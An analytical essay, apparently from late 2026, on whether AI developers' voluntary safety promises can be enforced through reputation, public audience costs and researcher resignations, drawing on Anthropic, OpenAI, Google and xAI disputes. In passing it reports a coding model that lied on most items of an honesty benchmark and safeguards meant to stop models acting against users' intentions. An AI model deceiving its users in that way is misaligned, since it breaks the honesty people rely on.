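Karnofsky doesn't believe that any frontier company would slow down significantly and unilaterally because of a policy like this. If he is right, a company would pause only when it already wanted to, so a commitment to pause wouldn't change what it does.

Anthropic's record mostly fits his view. The pause commitment was in force for 29 months and never led to a pause. Habryka had set up a prediction market on whether it would, as Hubinger expected, and by April 2026 the market probability was near zero. This is weak evidence, since a company that builds its safeguards in time never has to pause. The timing of Anthropic's decision to drop the commitment is stronger evidence. By Karnofsky's account, its leaders then saw a reasonable probability of reaching the next thresholds within two years, and he saw no plausible way to have the safeguards ready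 without something like a pause.

Anthropic did slow down later in 2026, without any general promise to do so. On 30 November it announced steps that included the six-week delay, which Amodei called voluntary and unilateral. He still considered a pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely. This leaves the decision to Anthropic, because the trigger is its own belief. thezvi had promised to admit that he was wrong if Anthropic ever made a serious sacrifice by pausing for an extended period. It is doubtful that a six-week delay to a training run that hadn't begun meets that condition. Even if it did, it wouldn't show that a rule can make a company stop against its own judgement.

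The commitment did change Anthropic's behavior in ways short of pausing. Karnofsky believes the company would not have made its models as resistant to misuse for chemical and biological weapons without something much like the old policy. Many teams had to cooperate, and a public goal backed by the leadership gave them a reason to prioritize the work. He thinks most of the old policy's force came from everyone at the company knowing about such goals, and he is fairly optimistic that the Roadmap's softer goals can work the same way. The goal that Anthropic met early in October somewhat supports this, but it didn't require the company to delay a model.

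In theory, too, a promise that a company can rewrite may make it pause when it otherwise wouldn't. Suppose the trust it would lose by rewriting the promise would leave it 5 points worse off. It will then keep the promise whenever waiting would leave it up to 5 points worse off, though it would have gone ahead in those cases if it had promised nothing. In a race for a very large prize, few decisions will be that close. The number depends on how much trust the company loses when it rewrites a promise, and on whether the people who stop trusting it can hurt it.

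## When reputation can enforce a promise

A company that breaks a promise may lose customers, investors and goodwill for years. If those losses would outweigh what it gains by breaking the promise, the company will keep it even though no court or regulator forces it to. Economists call this reputational enforcement, and a game repeated every year shows how much it can achieve.

Suppose a developer would immediately gain G points by breaking a safety promise. Outsiders find out with probability p. If they do, the developer loses L points in every later year, because people who trusted it buy less from it or offer it worse terms. The developer cares somewhat less about the future than the present, so it values a point next year at d points today, where d is below 1. It values a point the year after at d², and so on.

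The later losses add up to L × (d + d² + d³ + …), which equals L × d/(1 − d). The developer keeps its promise if the loss it expects is at least as large as the gain:

p × L × d/(1 − d) ≥ G

With p = 0.5, L = 1 and d = 0.9, the expected loss is 0.5 × 1 × 9 = 4.5 points. Breaking the promise is worthwhile only if it gains more than that.

Suppose there is also a 30% chance each year that the race ends because one company builds an AI so powerful that nobody's reputation with customers matters any more. A point next year then counts only if the race is still on, so d falls to 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The expected loss falls to 0.5 × 0.63/0.37 ≈ 0.85 points, and a company gains by breaking its promise whenever the breach brings in more than that.

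Better detection can't make up for this, because the threshold would be only 1.7 even if outsiders were certain to notice every breach. To get back to 4.5 with the original chance of detection, the yearly loss would have to be more than five times as large. The 30% is also the developer's own estimate, and overestimating it weakens the penalty just as overestimating the prize does.

### Why honest firms need something to lose

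The classic study of this mechanism, Klein and Leffler's *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981), considers firms that sell ordinary goods to customers who can't judge quality before they buy. In their model, no court enforces the firms' promises, and managers place no value on honesty for its own sake. But if a firm cheats, every customer learns of it immediately and never trusts the firm again.

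Even with such well-informed customers, a firm will cheat if competition has pushed its price down to its costs and it could recover those costs elsewhere, because it loses nothing by giving up future sales. It will stay honest only if it earns a yearly surplus worth more in total than the one-time gain from cheating. At an interest rate of 5%, a surplus of $1 million a year is worth $20 million today, so the firm would cheat only if it gained more than that. Customers provide the surplus by paying a higher price, which Klein and Leffler compare to protection money.

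Money that a firm has spent and can't recover works like collateral for its promises. If customers stop coming, a shop loses what it paid for an expensive sign with its name on it. An AI developer's chips are poor collateral because rivals would buy or rent them. Its brand is better because nobody else can use it.

Klein and Leffler add two points that matter for AI companies. First, a growing firm has more to lose. If the yearly loss in the example grew by 40% a year, the threshold with a 30% chance of the race ending would rise from 0.85 to about 2.7, although the gain from a breach might grow too. Second, a known end date destroys trust. A firm will cheat in its last year because it has no later sales to lose. Customers expect this and won't trust it that year, so it has nothing to protect in the year before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Trust can survive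 if customers know only that the firm will close someday, not when.

One of Klein and Leffler's examples is the taste of a hamburger. A customer notices a bad one, and most other people would agree that it was bad. He can eat somewhere else next time, and years of his business are worth more to the restaurant than the few cents it saved on the meat. AI safety promises often fail to meet one or more of these conditions.

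### A breach that outsiders can't see

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. It promised the effort 20% of "the compute we've secured to date" (the computing power used to train and run models) over four years. It disbanded the team in May 2024. Citing six people familiar with the team's work, Kahn (2024) then reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips.

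Outsiders could not have noticed this themselves, because OpenAI allocated its computing power in quarterly internal budgets. Kahn's sources would speak only anonymously, since they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. The news came out ten months after the promise, when the team no longer existed. A late discovery weakens the deterrent even if it is certain. In the example with the 30% chance of the race ending, an extra year's delay lowers the threshold from 0.85 to 0.54.

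Documents can surface much later still. According to Tech Brew, an April 2026 New Yorker investigation of OpenAI's safety commitments drew on hundreds of pages of internal documents that had not been public before.

OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote after resigning that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked him for his work and wrote that the company needed to keep improving its safety work to match the stakes. That summer, senators asked in the Office of Senator Schatz's *Letter to OpenAI* (2024) whether the company would honour the 20% commitment. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024) reported OpenAI's answer that it would continue to uphold the promise over multiple years. OpenAI added that the promise had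 always covered safety work across the whole company, not just one team.

The original announcement partly supports this answer, because it said OpenAI expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI made the promise while introducing the Superalignment team, so people had good reason to think that team would get most of the computing power. One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year.

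The four years don't end until July 2027, so even in December 2026 nobody can prove that OpenAI has broken the literal promise. The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total doubled every year, 5% of the 2023 amount would be 0.6% of what it had in the fourth year.

### Arguments about what counts as a breach

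Anyone can see when a promised safety report is missing. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its first safety report several weeks later. Critics said this broke Google's promises to publish such information when it releases a model. Google said the early version was experimental. Everyone agreed on the dates, so the argument was about whether giving the public an experimental model counts as releasing it.

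Gallagher made a similar argument in 2026 in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for The Midas Project, a group that tracks and criticises AI companies' safety policies. She reports that on 12 February Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's safety framework requires new evaluations after a "material increase in performance".

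When The Midas Project asked about them, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google's further safety evaluations had confirmed that the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along. She may be right, but only Google knows which model it was running.

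OpenAI had its own dispute that month over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classed as "High" in cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that this rating should have triggered safeguards to prevent the model from acting against its users' or developer's intentions. OpenAI replied that its framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found the wording unambiguous.

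A numerical threshold should be easier to apply. xAI published a draft framework in February 2025, when the Seoul signatories were due to publish theirs, but the draft was mostly placeholders. A fuller version followed in August, six months late. In it, xAI said it wouldn't deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on that test.

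xAI's answer was that it had designed this model for coding, so the threshold didn't apply. It is true that a programmer may care less than other users about what a coding assistant says in conversation. But Gallagher points out that coding models often act on their own, and dishonesty may be more dangerous in a model that acts than in one that only chats. If xAI had thought the test unsuitable for coding models, it could have written that into the framework a week earlier. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just inside the limit.

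These disputes reduce the penalty even when everyone knows what the company did. Suppose only 40% of the people who hear about a breach agree that it was one, and the rest find the company's explanation reasonable. The yearly loss then falls from 1 point to 0.4, and the threshold in the example falls from 0.85 to 0.34. A plausible excuse therefore helps a company even if most people don't believe it.

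### People who can't easily leave

Anthropic may never have made the vaguest of the disputed promises, which was not to advance the frontier of AI capabilities. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, came to believe that the company had this policy. A writer known as Gwern said that a conversation with Dario Amodei in October 2022 had left the same impression, that Anthropic would build leading models for safety research but release only second-best ones. In March 2024 the company released Claude 3 Opus, which it presented as ahead of its rivals' models.

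Some Anthropic employees later replied that this was never an explicit commitment, and was more like the company's priority at the time. Publicly, Anthropic had written only that it aimed to be "thoughtful" about demonstrating frontier capabilities. It held back its first chatbot in 2022, which fits what the two men remembered. But outsiders can't check what someone said in a private conversation, and the people who were there may sincerely disagree about whether the speaker made a promise or described a plan.

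Even an investor who felt misled would have had few ways to punish the company. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, and refusing to invest again does little harm if other investors are waiting. The investor would also have profited from Claude 3 Opus doing well. A hamburger customer gains nothing when a restaurant cheats him, so he has more reason to punish it.

Ordinary customers can switch to another AI company, but a broken safety promise gives most of them little reason to, because such promises mostly protect people other than the buyer. When OpenAI's Superalignment team was short of chips, people who used ChatGPT to write emails didn't get worse emails. Customers who do care may find that the alternatives look no better. A customer who left xAI over its honesty threshold could go to OpenAI, which had its own disputed promise about computing power, or to Google, which had published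 a safety report late.

Klein and Leffler noted that reputation fails if customers can't tell which firm sold them a bad product, because the whole industry then shares the blame. It also fails if people conclude from one company's breach that no AI company keeps its word. If four companies share the blame equally, the one responsible bears only a quarter of it. A developer has even less to lose with critics who already think all safety promises are worthless.

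### When the present gain is larger

Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard policies like Anthropic's once they became inconvenient, as Gallagher recounts. They argued that the investors and computing providers who pay for billion-dollar training runs wouldn't tolerate safety commitments that reduced their returns. In the repeated game, keeping a promise can therefore also damage a developer's reputation, because investors may lose confidence in a developer that pauses.

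Suppose a developer would lose 1 point a year from breaking a promise, because people who care about safety would trust it less, and 0.6 points a year from keeping it, because investors would offer worse terms. It would then lose only 0.4 points a year more by breaking the promise than by keeping it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, gave a reason of this kind for the February 2026 revision when he told TIME that the company couldn't make commitments by itself while competitors were "blazing ahead".

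But investors don't always want speed. An investor who expects to hold shares for ten years has reason to fear a disaster that would bring lawsuits or harsh regulation. Hermle and Leicht's argument is strongest when the company needs a lot of new money soon, because it then has to satisfy whoever will provide that money.

### What broken promises have cost in sales

Anthropic's revenue shows no obvious penalty for dropping its pause commitment. On 12 February 2026, twelve days before it dropped the commitment, the company put its revenue run rate (recent sales scaled up to a full year) at $14 billion. That spring, Gallagher cited reports that the figure was close to $20 billion. She also put OpenAI's valuation at $730 billion, nearly two years after Kahn reported that the company's Superalignment team hadn't received its promised computing power.

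These figures don't show what the breaches cost, because nobody knows how much the companies would have earned otherwise. If the revision lost Anthropic 5% of its sales, the run rate would have been about $21 billion without it instead of $20 billion, and a loss of that size would not stand out in a company growing so fast. Sales also depend on new models, prices and computing power. Business customers may be unable to leave until their contracts end, and many may never have heard of the change.

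The revision may even have increased sales. A customer who builds a product on Claude wants assurance that better versions will keep coming, so a company that has promised to pause is a riskier supplier for that customer. A better test would compare customers whose contracts came up for renewal just before the revision with those whose contracts came up just after, but only Anthropic has the data to do this.

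In Klein and Leffler's model, every customer abandons a firm that cheats. The figures do rule out a collapse like that at either company.

### What happened to companies that missed climate targets

Corporate climate targets offer better data because many companies made similar promises with the same deadline. Shirley Lu of Harvard Business School and her colleagues followed 1,041 companies with targets to cut emissions by 2020. Of these, 633 met their targets, 88 missed them, and 320 stopped reporting on progress, so their targets in effect disappeared. Trellis' *The consequences of missing emissions targets* reverses the first two figures, giving 88 successes and 633 failures, but CarbonCopy reports that 9% of the companies failed, which is consistent with 88 failures.

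Finnair was one of the companies whose targets disappeared. In 2020, its financial statements didn't mention the old target but included two new ones, for 2025 and 2045, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025).

The researchers checked whether the companies that failed had bad press, a fall in the share price, more shareholder resolutions, or lower ratings for environmental and social conduct. On average, they found no change in any of these. Yet companies had gained favourable coverage and better ratings when they announced their targets. This is the version of the three-step game in which a company gains goodwill by promising and faces no penalty for breaking the promise.

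With only 88 failures, the study could have missed a small penalty, especially in share prices, which move for many other reasons. But the failures clearly got little press coverage. A search of two business news databases found stories about only three of them, Columbia News Service reported. None of the companies had issued a press release about missing its target. Of 78 sustainability reports from these companies, 26 acknowledged the missed target, and only 16 used a plain word such as "failed" or "missed".

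The three exceptions, FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear, had all openly admitted missing their targets. News headlines reported the misses by FedEx and Kraft Heinz, and both companies' shares then fell relative to the market. Both later received shareholder proposals on the environment. Three companies are too few to prove a pattern, but they suggest that people may punish a missed target once they hear about it.

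If so, a company does better to let a target disappear than to admit missing it. Lu estimates that almost two-thirds of the companies with disappeared targets for absolute emissions had in fact missed them. If the same share held for all 320 companies, about 210 failures would have gone unreported, more than twice as many as the 88 that became public. In the earlier example of developers that publish danger scores, silence revealed the worst scores because the public knew that every developer had one. Finnair's silence revealed less because few people were waiting for its 2020 figures.

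A broken promise by OpenAI or Google is much more likely to become public than one by a clothing manufacturer, because there are far fewer AI developers, journalists cover them constantly, and groups such as The Midas Project compare their promises with their releases. But we can't tell from the climate study whether AI customers would act on the news.

### Customers who pay for trust

Reputation is more likely to enforce a promise when the customers are businesses and governments than when they are people using a chatbot at home. A large organisation has lawyers and security staff who read a supplier's policies, so it is more likely to notice a breach. It also spends enough that losing its business would hurt the supplier, and it may suffer directly if a model misbehaves.

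Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled a market in which one developer sells an AI model to several competing firms. In one example, the firms are travel agencies that use the model to answer customers' questions, and it might give bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Bad advice would damage an agency's reputation, so the agency will pay the developer for a safer model or spend its own money on making the model safer. Competition generally makes such firms invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits.

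The developer also has a reason to invest in safety, even if nobody blames it for accidents, because it can charge more for a safer model. But it may invest too little. Suppose extra safety training costs the developer 6 points and is worth 10 points to the travel agencies. If bargaining gives the developer only half of that value, it would receive 5 points for spending 6, so it doesn't do the training. Tsoy's results are theoretical, and he limits them to everyday errors, excluding catastrophic risks.

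This limit matters because a bank mainly wants a model that gives accurate answers and doesn't leak its data. It has much less reason to pay for a developer's promise to pause before training something dangerous, since a catastrophe would hurt the bank's competitors just as much. A government is different because it is responsible for everyone a catastrophe would hurt.

Trust in one promise can still depend on whether another is kept. The bank can't inspect how a developer stores its data, so it has to rely partly on the developer's general honesty. If the developer breaks a well-known safety promise, the bank may start to doubt what it has been told about security. The developer could then lose business unrelated to the safety promise.

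Suppose businesses and governments spend $10 billion a year with a developer, including $500 million extra because they trust it. Assume a breach has an even chance of being detected and the race has a 30% chance of ending each year. The risk of losing the extra $500 million a year then deters only breaches worth less than about $430 million. If customers would leave altogether, costing the developer $3 billion a year in profit, that threat would deter breaches worth up to about $2.6 billion. The risk of such losses might make the developer publish a safety report on time, but not give up a lead it thinks is worth $100 billion.

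## Whether the public punishes a broken pledge

A chief executive may also keep a promise because breaking it would put his own job at risk. Political scientists have studied this kind of pressure on presidents and prime ministers who threaten other countries. They use the term "audience cost" for the standing a leader loses with onlookers by saying one thing in public and then doing another.

Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modelled a crisis as a contest of nerves between two leaders, each of whom can attack, escalate or back down at any moment. A leader who backs down pays an audience cost, which grows as the public confrontation goes on. In a simple case, the theory works like this:

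1. A president announces that he will send troops if a foreign army doesn't stop attacking its neighbour.
2. If he then does nothing, voters think less of him and may remove him from office.
3. The attacker knows this, and so takes the public threat more seriously than a private one.

Suppose fighting would leave the president 5 points worse off than giving way, and voters' anger at an empty threat would cause him to lose 8 points. Once he has made the threat he will fight, although he wouldn't have fought otherwise. A president who would lose 12 points by fighting would still back down and lose the 8, so he has a good reason not to make the threat. The threat therefore commits the first president to fighting, and the attacker can infer from it that he probably isn't a president who would back down. Fearon concluded that democracies should be able to signal their intentions more credibly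 than dictatorships, because their leaders face stronger audiences at home.

This kind of punishment differs from losing future business. Customers leave a dishonest firm to avoid being cheated again, but the voters who punish a president's empty threat weren't its target. The penalty also falls on the person who made the decision, and it can come quickly. In the earlier example, where a developer lost trust over many years, a 30% yearly chance of the race ending removed about four-fifths of the penalty for a breach. If a board dismissed its chief executive within a month, that chance would barely reduce the penalty.

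### Experiments with imaginary presidents

*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz, 2007) found the first direct evidence of audience costs by putting experiments into opinion surveys. Participants read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. In some versions the US president said he would stay out and did, while in others he threatened to intervene and then didn't. *Backing Out or Backing In?* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues) reports that approval was about 16 percentage points lower after the empty threat, and that 72% of respondents attributed their disapproval to the president's inconsistency.

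This comparison has a weakness because the president who backed down had also made a threat, and some people dislike threats whether or not the president carries them out. In *Decomposing Audience Costs*, Kertzer and Brutger (2016) used an experiment to separate disapproval of the threat from disapproval of backing down. They concluded that the usual design may exaggerate how much people care about inconsistency, and that the public's reaction depends a lot on who the leader's supporters are.

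A promise to hold back an AI model is a promise not to do something, so it is closer to a president's promise to stay out of a war than to an empty threat of war. Levy and colleagues tested the case in which a president makes that promise and then enters the war. In the summer of 2014, they showed 2,226 Americans online one of six versions of the story.

| What the president said | What he did | New information cited? | Share who approved |
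|---|---|---|---|
| Would stay out | Stayed out | No | 51% |
| Would send troops | Stayed out | No | 29% |
| Would send troops | Stayed out | Yes | 65% |
| Would send troops | Sent troops | No | 53% |
| Would stay out | Sent troops | No | 41% |
| Would stay out | Sent troops | Yes | 51% |

Breaking a threat reduced approval by 22 points and breaking a promise to stay out reduced it by 12. Both comparisons hold the outcome fixed, so the drops don't simply reflect people's views on war.

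People could mind both kinds of inconsistency equally and still produce the gaps of 22 and 12 points if they also dislike threats. Suppose a president loses 17 points for either kind of inconsistency and another 5 for making any threat. The president who drops his threat then loses 22 points compared with one who always stayed out. The president who breaks his promise to stay out loses 17, but he is compared with one who lost 5 for making a threat, so the gap is 12. Levy and colleagues suggest other explanations. People may have taken "stay out" to mean "stay out for now", and those who read about the president going in were more likely to assume that he had learned something new.

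An excuse made a large difference. When the president cited new information, the penalty for going in after all shrank to 2 points, which could easily be chance. With that excuse, the president who dropped his threat also did better than the one who had never made it. An earlier experiment by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz, published in 2012, had a similar result. Levy and colleagues report that 39% approved of a leader who backed down citing new information and 33% approved of one who had never got involved, though that gap wasn't statistically significant.

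In Levy and colleagues' main experiment, the excuse of new intelligence came with the news that military experts agreed with the president. A follow-up survey tested the two separately and found that each softened the penalty, with new intelligence softening it slightly more.

People also seem to dislike inconsistency in leaders they have no connection to. Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019) describes an experiment in which some Americans judged their own president and others judged the leader of a named foreign state. Both leaders lost approval for going back on their word. Concern for their own country's reputation would not explain why Americans disapproved of the foreign leader. This makes it more plausible that people would disapprove of a chief executive who breaks a safety promise, even if they have no connection to the company.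 But expressing disapproval in a survey takes little effort and does not by itself harm the leader.

### Do leaders pay in practice?

Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for audience costs in real crises since 1945, including Suez, the Cuban missile crisis and the Iran hostage crisis. They found hardly any. In these cases, no public that opposed using force punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. Where audience costs played a minor part, the public had usually wanted a hard line before the leader made any threat.

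One reason is that leaders seldom make threats so clear that they can't back out. The Eisenhower administration promised to answer aggression "at places and with means of our own choosing". A leader who wants to back down can say that the other side didn't do quite what he had warned against, or that he has carried out the threat in some more limited way. xAI made the first kind of excuse when it said that its honesty threshold didn't apply to a coding model.

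Snyder and Borghard also argue that people care more about whether a policy is good than about whether it matches what the leader said, and that they care about their country's honour even when the leader hasn't promised anything. The second point matters for AI companies because the public would be furious with a company whose model caused a disaster, whether or not the company had promised to hold the model back. If the disaster would take away 100 points without a promise and 103 with one, the promise adds only 3 points to the company's incentive to be careful.

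Defenders of the theory reply that audience costs are hard to see in the historical record. A leader who expects voters to punish an empty threat severely won't make one, so historians will mostly see threats that leaders could drop without much punishment. Marc Trachtenberg made a separate historical case against the theory. In *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences*, Slantchev (2012) objected that much of Trachtenberg's evidence was unpersuasive and that he had ignored how the theory had developed since 1994.

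*Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018) fits a mathematical model to disputes between states to estimate audience costs for 125 countries. In these estimates, higher audience costs make a country more likely to stand firm once a dispute has begun. They also make it more likely to start one, because it expects its opponent to back down. The estimates depend on the model being right, but they are a reason to doubt that the historical cases settle the question.

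None of these studies is about a company. Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment by Takei, which found that audience costs can help make a state's assurances credible, not only its threats. An assurance is closer to a safety promise than a threat is, but this experiment is still about governments.

### From presidents to chief executives

Audience costs hold a chief executive to a promise only if someone knows what he promised, can punish him for breaking it, and rejects his excuse.

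Usually only directors can remove a chief executive, so his position is more like that of a dictator who depends on a few powerful supporters than that of a president who answers to voters. Snyder and Borghard allow that the theory may extend to such dictators, if their supporters can hold them accountable. The supporters also have to want the promise kept. Anthropic's board approves changes to the company's safety policy, so the people best placed to punish the February 2026 change had agreed to it. Directors who objected could have voted against the change, but after approving it, the board would have had trouble dismissing Dario Amodei for it.

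Employees can punish a chief executive by leaving, and investors can refuse him money. The general public mostly has to work through politicians, which makes it hard to punish one company without punishing the others. Suppose a new law would leave every AI developer 10 points worse off, and one company's broken promise raises the chance of that law by 5 percentage points. That company expects to lose half a point, and so does each rival that kept its promise.

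The public may also never hear about the promise. Participants in the experiments read about the president's words and his later actions in the same short text. Safety frameworks are long documents, and years can pass between a promise and its breach. If 10% of the public knew about a promise, half of those people heard that the company had dropped it, and approval fell by 12 points among those who heard, the company's overall approval would fall by 0.6 points.

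A chief executive may not be able to increase the public penalty for breaking a pledge by promising more emphatically. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, ask whether presidents can control the size of an audience cost. On their reading, Tomz found that leaders who backed down after fighting had begun faced a larger penalty, but found no evidence that a president could increase it before then. If companies are similar, abandoning a pause visibly under way would anger people more than deleting a promise to pause, which Anthropic did without ever having paused under it.

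### "Our rivals did not stop"

The most obvious excuse for breaking a promise to pause is that competitors did not pause. This excuse resembles the new information in the experiments, because the company can say that it expected others to follow when it made the promise and has since learned that they won't. Pausing alone would then do less good than it had hoped. Someone who cares mainly about results may find this argument reasonable.

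But the experiments don't match the AI case exactly. In them, the new information showed that the president's original plan was against the national interest, and independent experts agreed. An AI company judges for itself what its rivals' behaviour implies, and it profits if it decides to continue. Rivalry was also not new in 2026. Anthropic had allowed for careless competitors in the first version of its policy, so a reader could fairly ask what it had learned since then that made a broader exception necessary.

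Other people's behaviour can make an excuse for breaking a pledge more convincing. *Untying Hands* (2022) reports experiments in which a threatened country could reduce how much the public punished the other side for dropping the threat. It did this by making a threat of its own, offering reassurance, or changing how people saw the rights and wrongs of the dispute. By analogy, a company gains an excuse to break its promise when a rival speeds up or an official calls a pause irresponsible. A rival that publicly holds back removes that excuse for as long as it continues to do so.

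No published experiment seems to have tested how people react when an AI company breaks a safety promise, or whether this excuse works. No 2026 poll seems to cover Anthropic's change either. General polls about trust in AI companies are no substitute, because someone may distrust a company without knowing or caring what it promised.

A useful experiment could borrow Levy and colleagues' design. One group would read that a company had released a powerful model before its safeguards were ready. A second would also read that the company had promised not to, and a third would read all of this and that a rival had already released a similar model. Comparing the first two groups would show how much the broken promise itself mattered, and comparing the second and third would show how well the excuse worked. Researchers should then ask participants what they would do in response, such as canceling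 a subscription or supporting a stricter law, because approval ratings alone don't show whether a company would lose anything.

### The reaction to Anthropic's change

When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, most press coverage described the decision as a retreat from the company's central safety promise. The Wall Street Journal reported in its headline that Anthropic had dialled back its commitments, and reports commonly gave competition as the reason. At least some of the public could have learned of the change within days, whereas the under-resourcing of OpenAI's Superalignment team took ten months to come out.

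People who follow AI safety closely were much angrier. Some of them had supported Anthropic, or made career decisions, partly because of what they thought it had promised. Several said it should stop using "commitment" for anything it was free to abandon and say "intention" instead. They also compared the change with the earlier argument over whether Anthropic had promised not to advance the frontier of AI capabilities.

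This was criticism, but a penalty means that Anthropic or its leaders lost something they would have kept if they hadn't broken the promise. There is little evidence of such a loss. Amodei was still running the company in November. No legislature or regulator seems to have acted against Anthropic because of the change. After the change, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers still graded Anthropic's safety framework above those of its main rivals. An audience that ranks companies against each other won't punish one much for getting worse if it remains ahead of the rest.

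The critics' arguments partly support Snyder and Borghard. Even people who wanted Anthropic to pause rarely said it should do so merely because it had promised to. They thought a pause was a good idea, or that the company had misled people and should answer for breaking its promise even if breaking it was the right decision. Their opinion of the company also depended on its other actions. Some of those who were angriest about the safety policy gave Anthropic credit for standing firm in a separate confrontation with the Department of War at about the same time.

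Anthropic did lose some credibility with these critics, who say they will give its next promise less weight. That could matter if Anthropic later needs them to believe, for instance, that it will match a rival's pause. The loss would be larger if they had votes on the board or could block a share offering.

The anger may have had an effect the critics did not want. Some of them complained that Karnofsky was treating it as one more reason to avoid hard commitments. In the three-step game, a penalty for breaking promises can deter a careless developer from making them, and it might also deter a careful developer that fears making a mistake. Presidents avoid clear threats for much the same reason. If other companies learn from Anthropic's experience that a precise promise brings more abuse than a vague one, they will probably write vaguer promises.

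## Researchers who could leave or speak out

Researchers can punish a broken promise more directly than most outsiders can, because the company needs them to build its next model. They also tend to find out early. Members of OpenAI's Superalignment team knew before journalists did that they weren't getting the promised computing power. Some researchers choose an employer partly for its safety promises, so a breach removes one of their reasons for staying.

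Suppose a company would be 200 points worse off if all its researchers left, and each researcher matters equally. If 10% of them would resign over a broken promise, the company expects to lose 20 points by breaking it. Fear of resignations will then stop the company only if it would gain less than 20 points from the breach. In general, this fear prevents a breach only if the share of researchers who would leave, multiplied by the loss if all of them left, exceeds the gain from the breach.

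This threat can be weak, though, because safety researchers are the most likely to resign over a broken safety promise and the easiest for a careless company to do without. Suppose a company values its safety staff at 10 points and its other researchers at 190. If half of the safety staff and 2% of the others leave, it loses 5 + 3.8 = 8.8 of those 200 points.

### Waiting for someone else to resign first

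A researcher who resigns alone gives up her salary and probably changes nothing, so she may wait to see what her colleagues do. Suppose ten researchers object to a breach. The first would resign regardless, the second would resign once one colleague had, the third once two had, and so on up to the tenth, who would wait for the other nine. The first resignation then leads to the second, and the second to the third, until all ten have left.

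Now suppose the researcher who was waiting for one colleague to resign decides to wait for two. The first researcher resigns and nobody follows, so the company loses one person instead of ten, although the group's opinions have hardly changed. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described such chain reactions in 1978. Because one person's decision can stop them, it is risky to infer from a single resignation that everyone else is content.

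A joint letter can solve the problem if the signers promise to resign once enough colleagues have signed. Then nobody risks resigning alone, and managers can see how many people they might lose. But signing is much easier than resigning, so managers may suspect a bluff.

### OpenAI's staff against its board

OpenAI had promised that a non-profit board would control the company and put its mission of benefiting humanity ahead of investors' profits. The board's power to dismiss the chief executive did much to make this promise believable. On 17 November 2023, the board used that power to dismiss Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it.

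The following Monday, employees circulated a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. Shontell's *The OpenAI saga is far from over* (2023) reported more than 500 signatures that morning. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) reported more than 700 by mid-afternoon, and The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported that 747 of the 770 employees had signed by the end of the day.

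The board had reason to take the threat seriously. The signers wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone, and Jones (2023) reported in *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* that the head of Salesforce was recruiting too. Altman was back by 22 November, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. He agreed to an internal investigation and rejoined the board after it concluded in March 2024 that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

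So staff can overturn a company's most important decision within a week, without most of them having to leave. But here they defeated the board, whose job was to hold the company to its mission. Many staff may not have seen it that way, because the board never clearly explained why it dismissed Altman. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said the following May that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

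Employees also had money at stake. They were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and Shontell thought the sale was "as good as dead" without Altman. She had also heard that one of the investment firms had helped draft the letter.

The number of signatures probably overstates how many people were ready to quit. Wccftech relayed later interviews in which one employee said nobody wanted to work at Microsoft, whose offer was only verbal, and others said they had felt pressure to sign. Once nearly everyone had signed, anyone who hadn't would have stood out if Altman returned. The board couldn't tell how much of the threat was a bluff, and if it had wrongly dismissed the threat, it would have been left with almost no company.

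### The departures of 2024

The next group to leave was much smaller. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024, and several others working on safety or policy left that spring. The promise in question concerned the team's share of computing power, though some of those who left had wider worries. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI.

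OpenAI responded by disbanding the Superalignment team instead of giving it the promised chips. Later that month, the board set up a safety committee with Altman as one of its members. The team had about 20 people in late 2023, when OpenAI employed 770, so losing all of them would have cut its staff by less than 3%. The resignations brought OpenAI weeks of bad publicity but didn't threaten its ability to build models.

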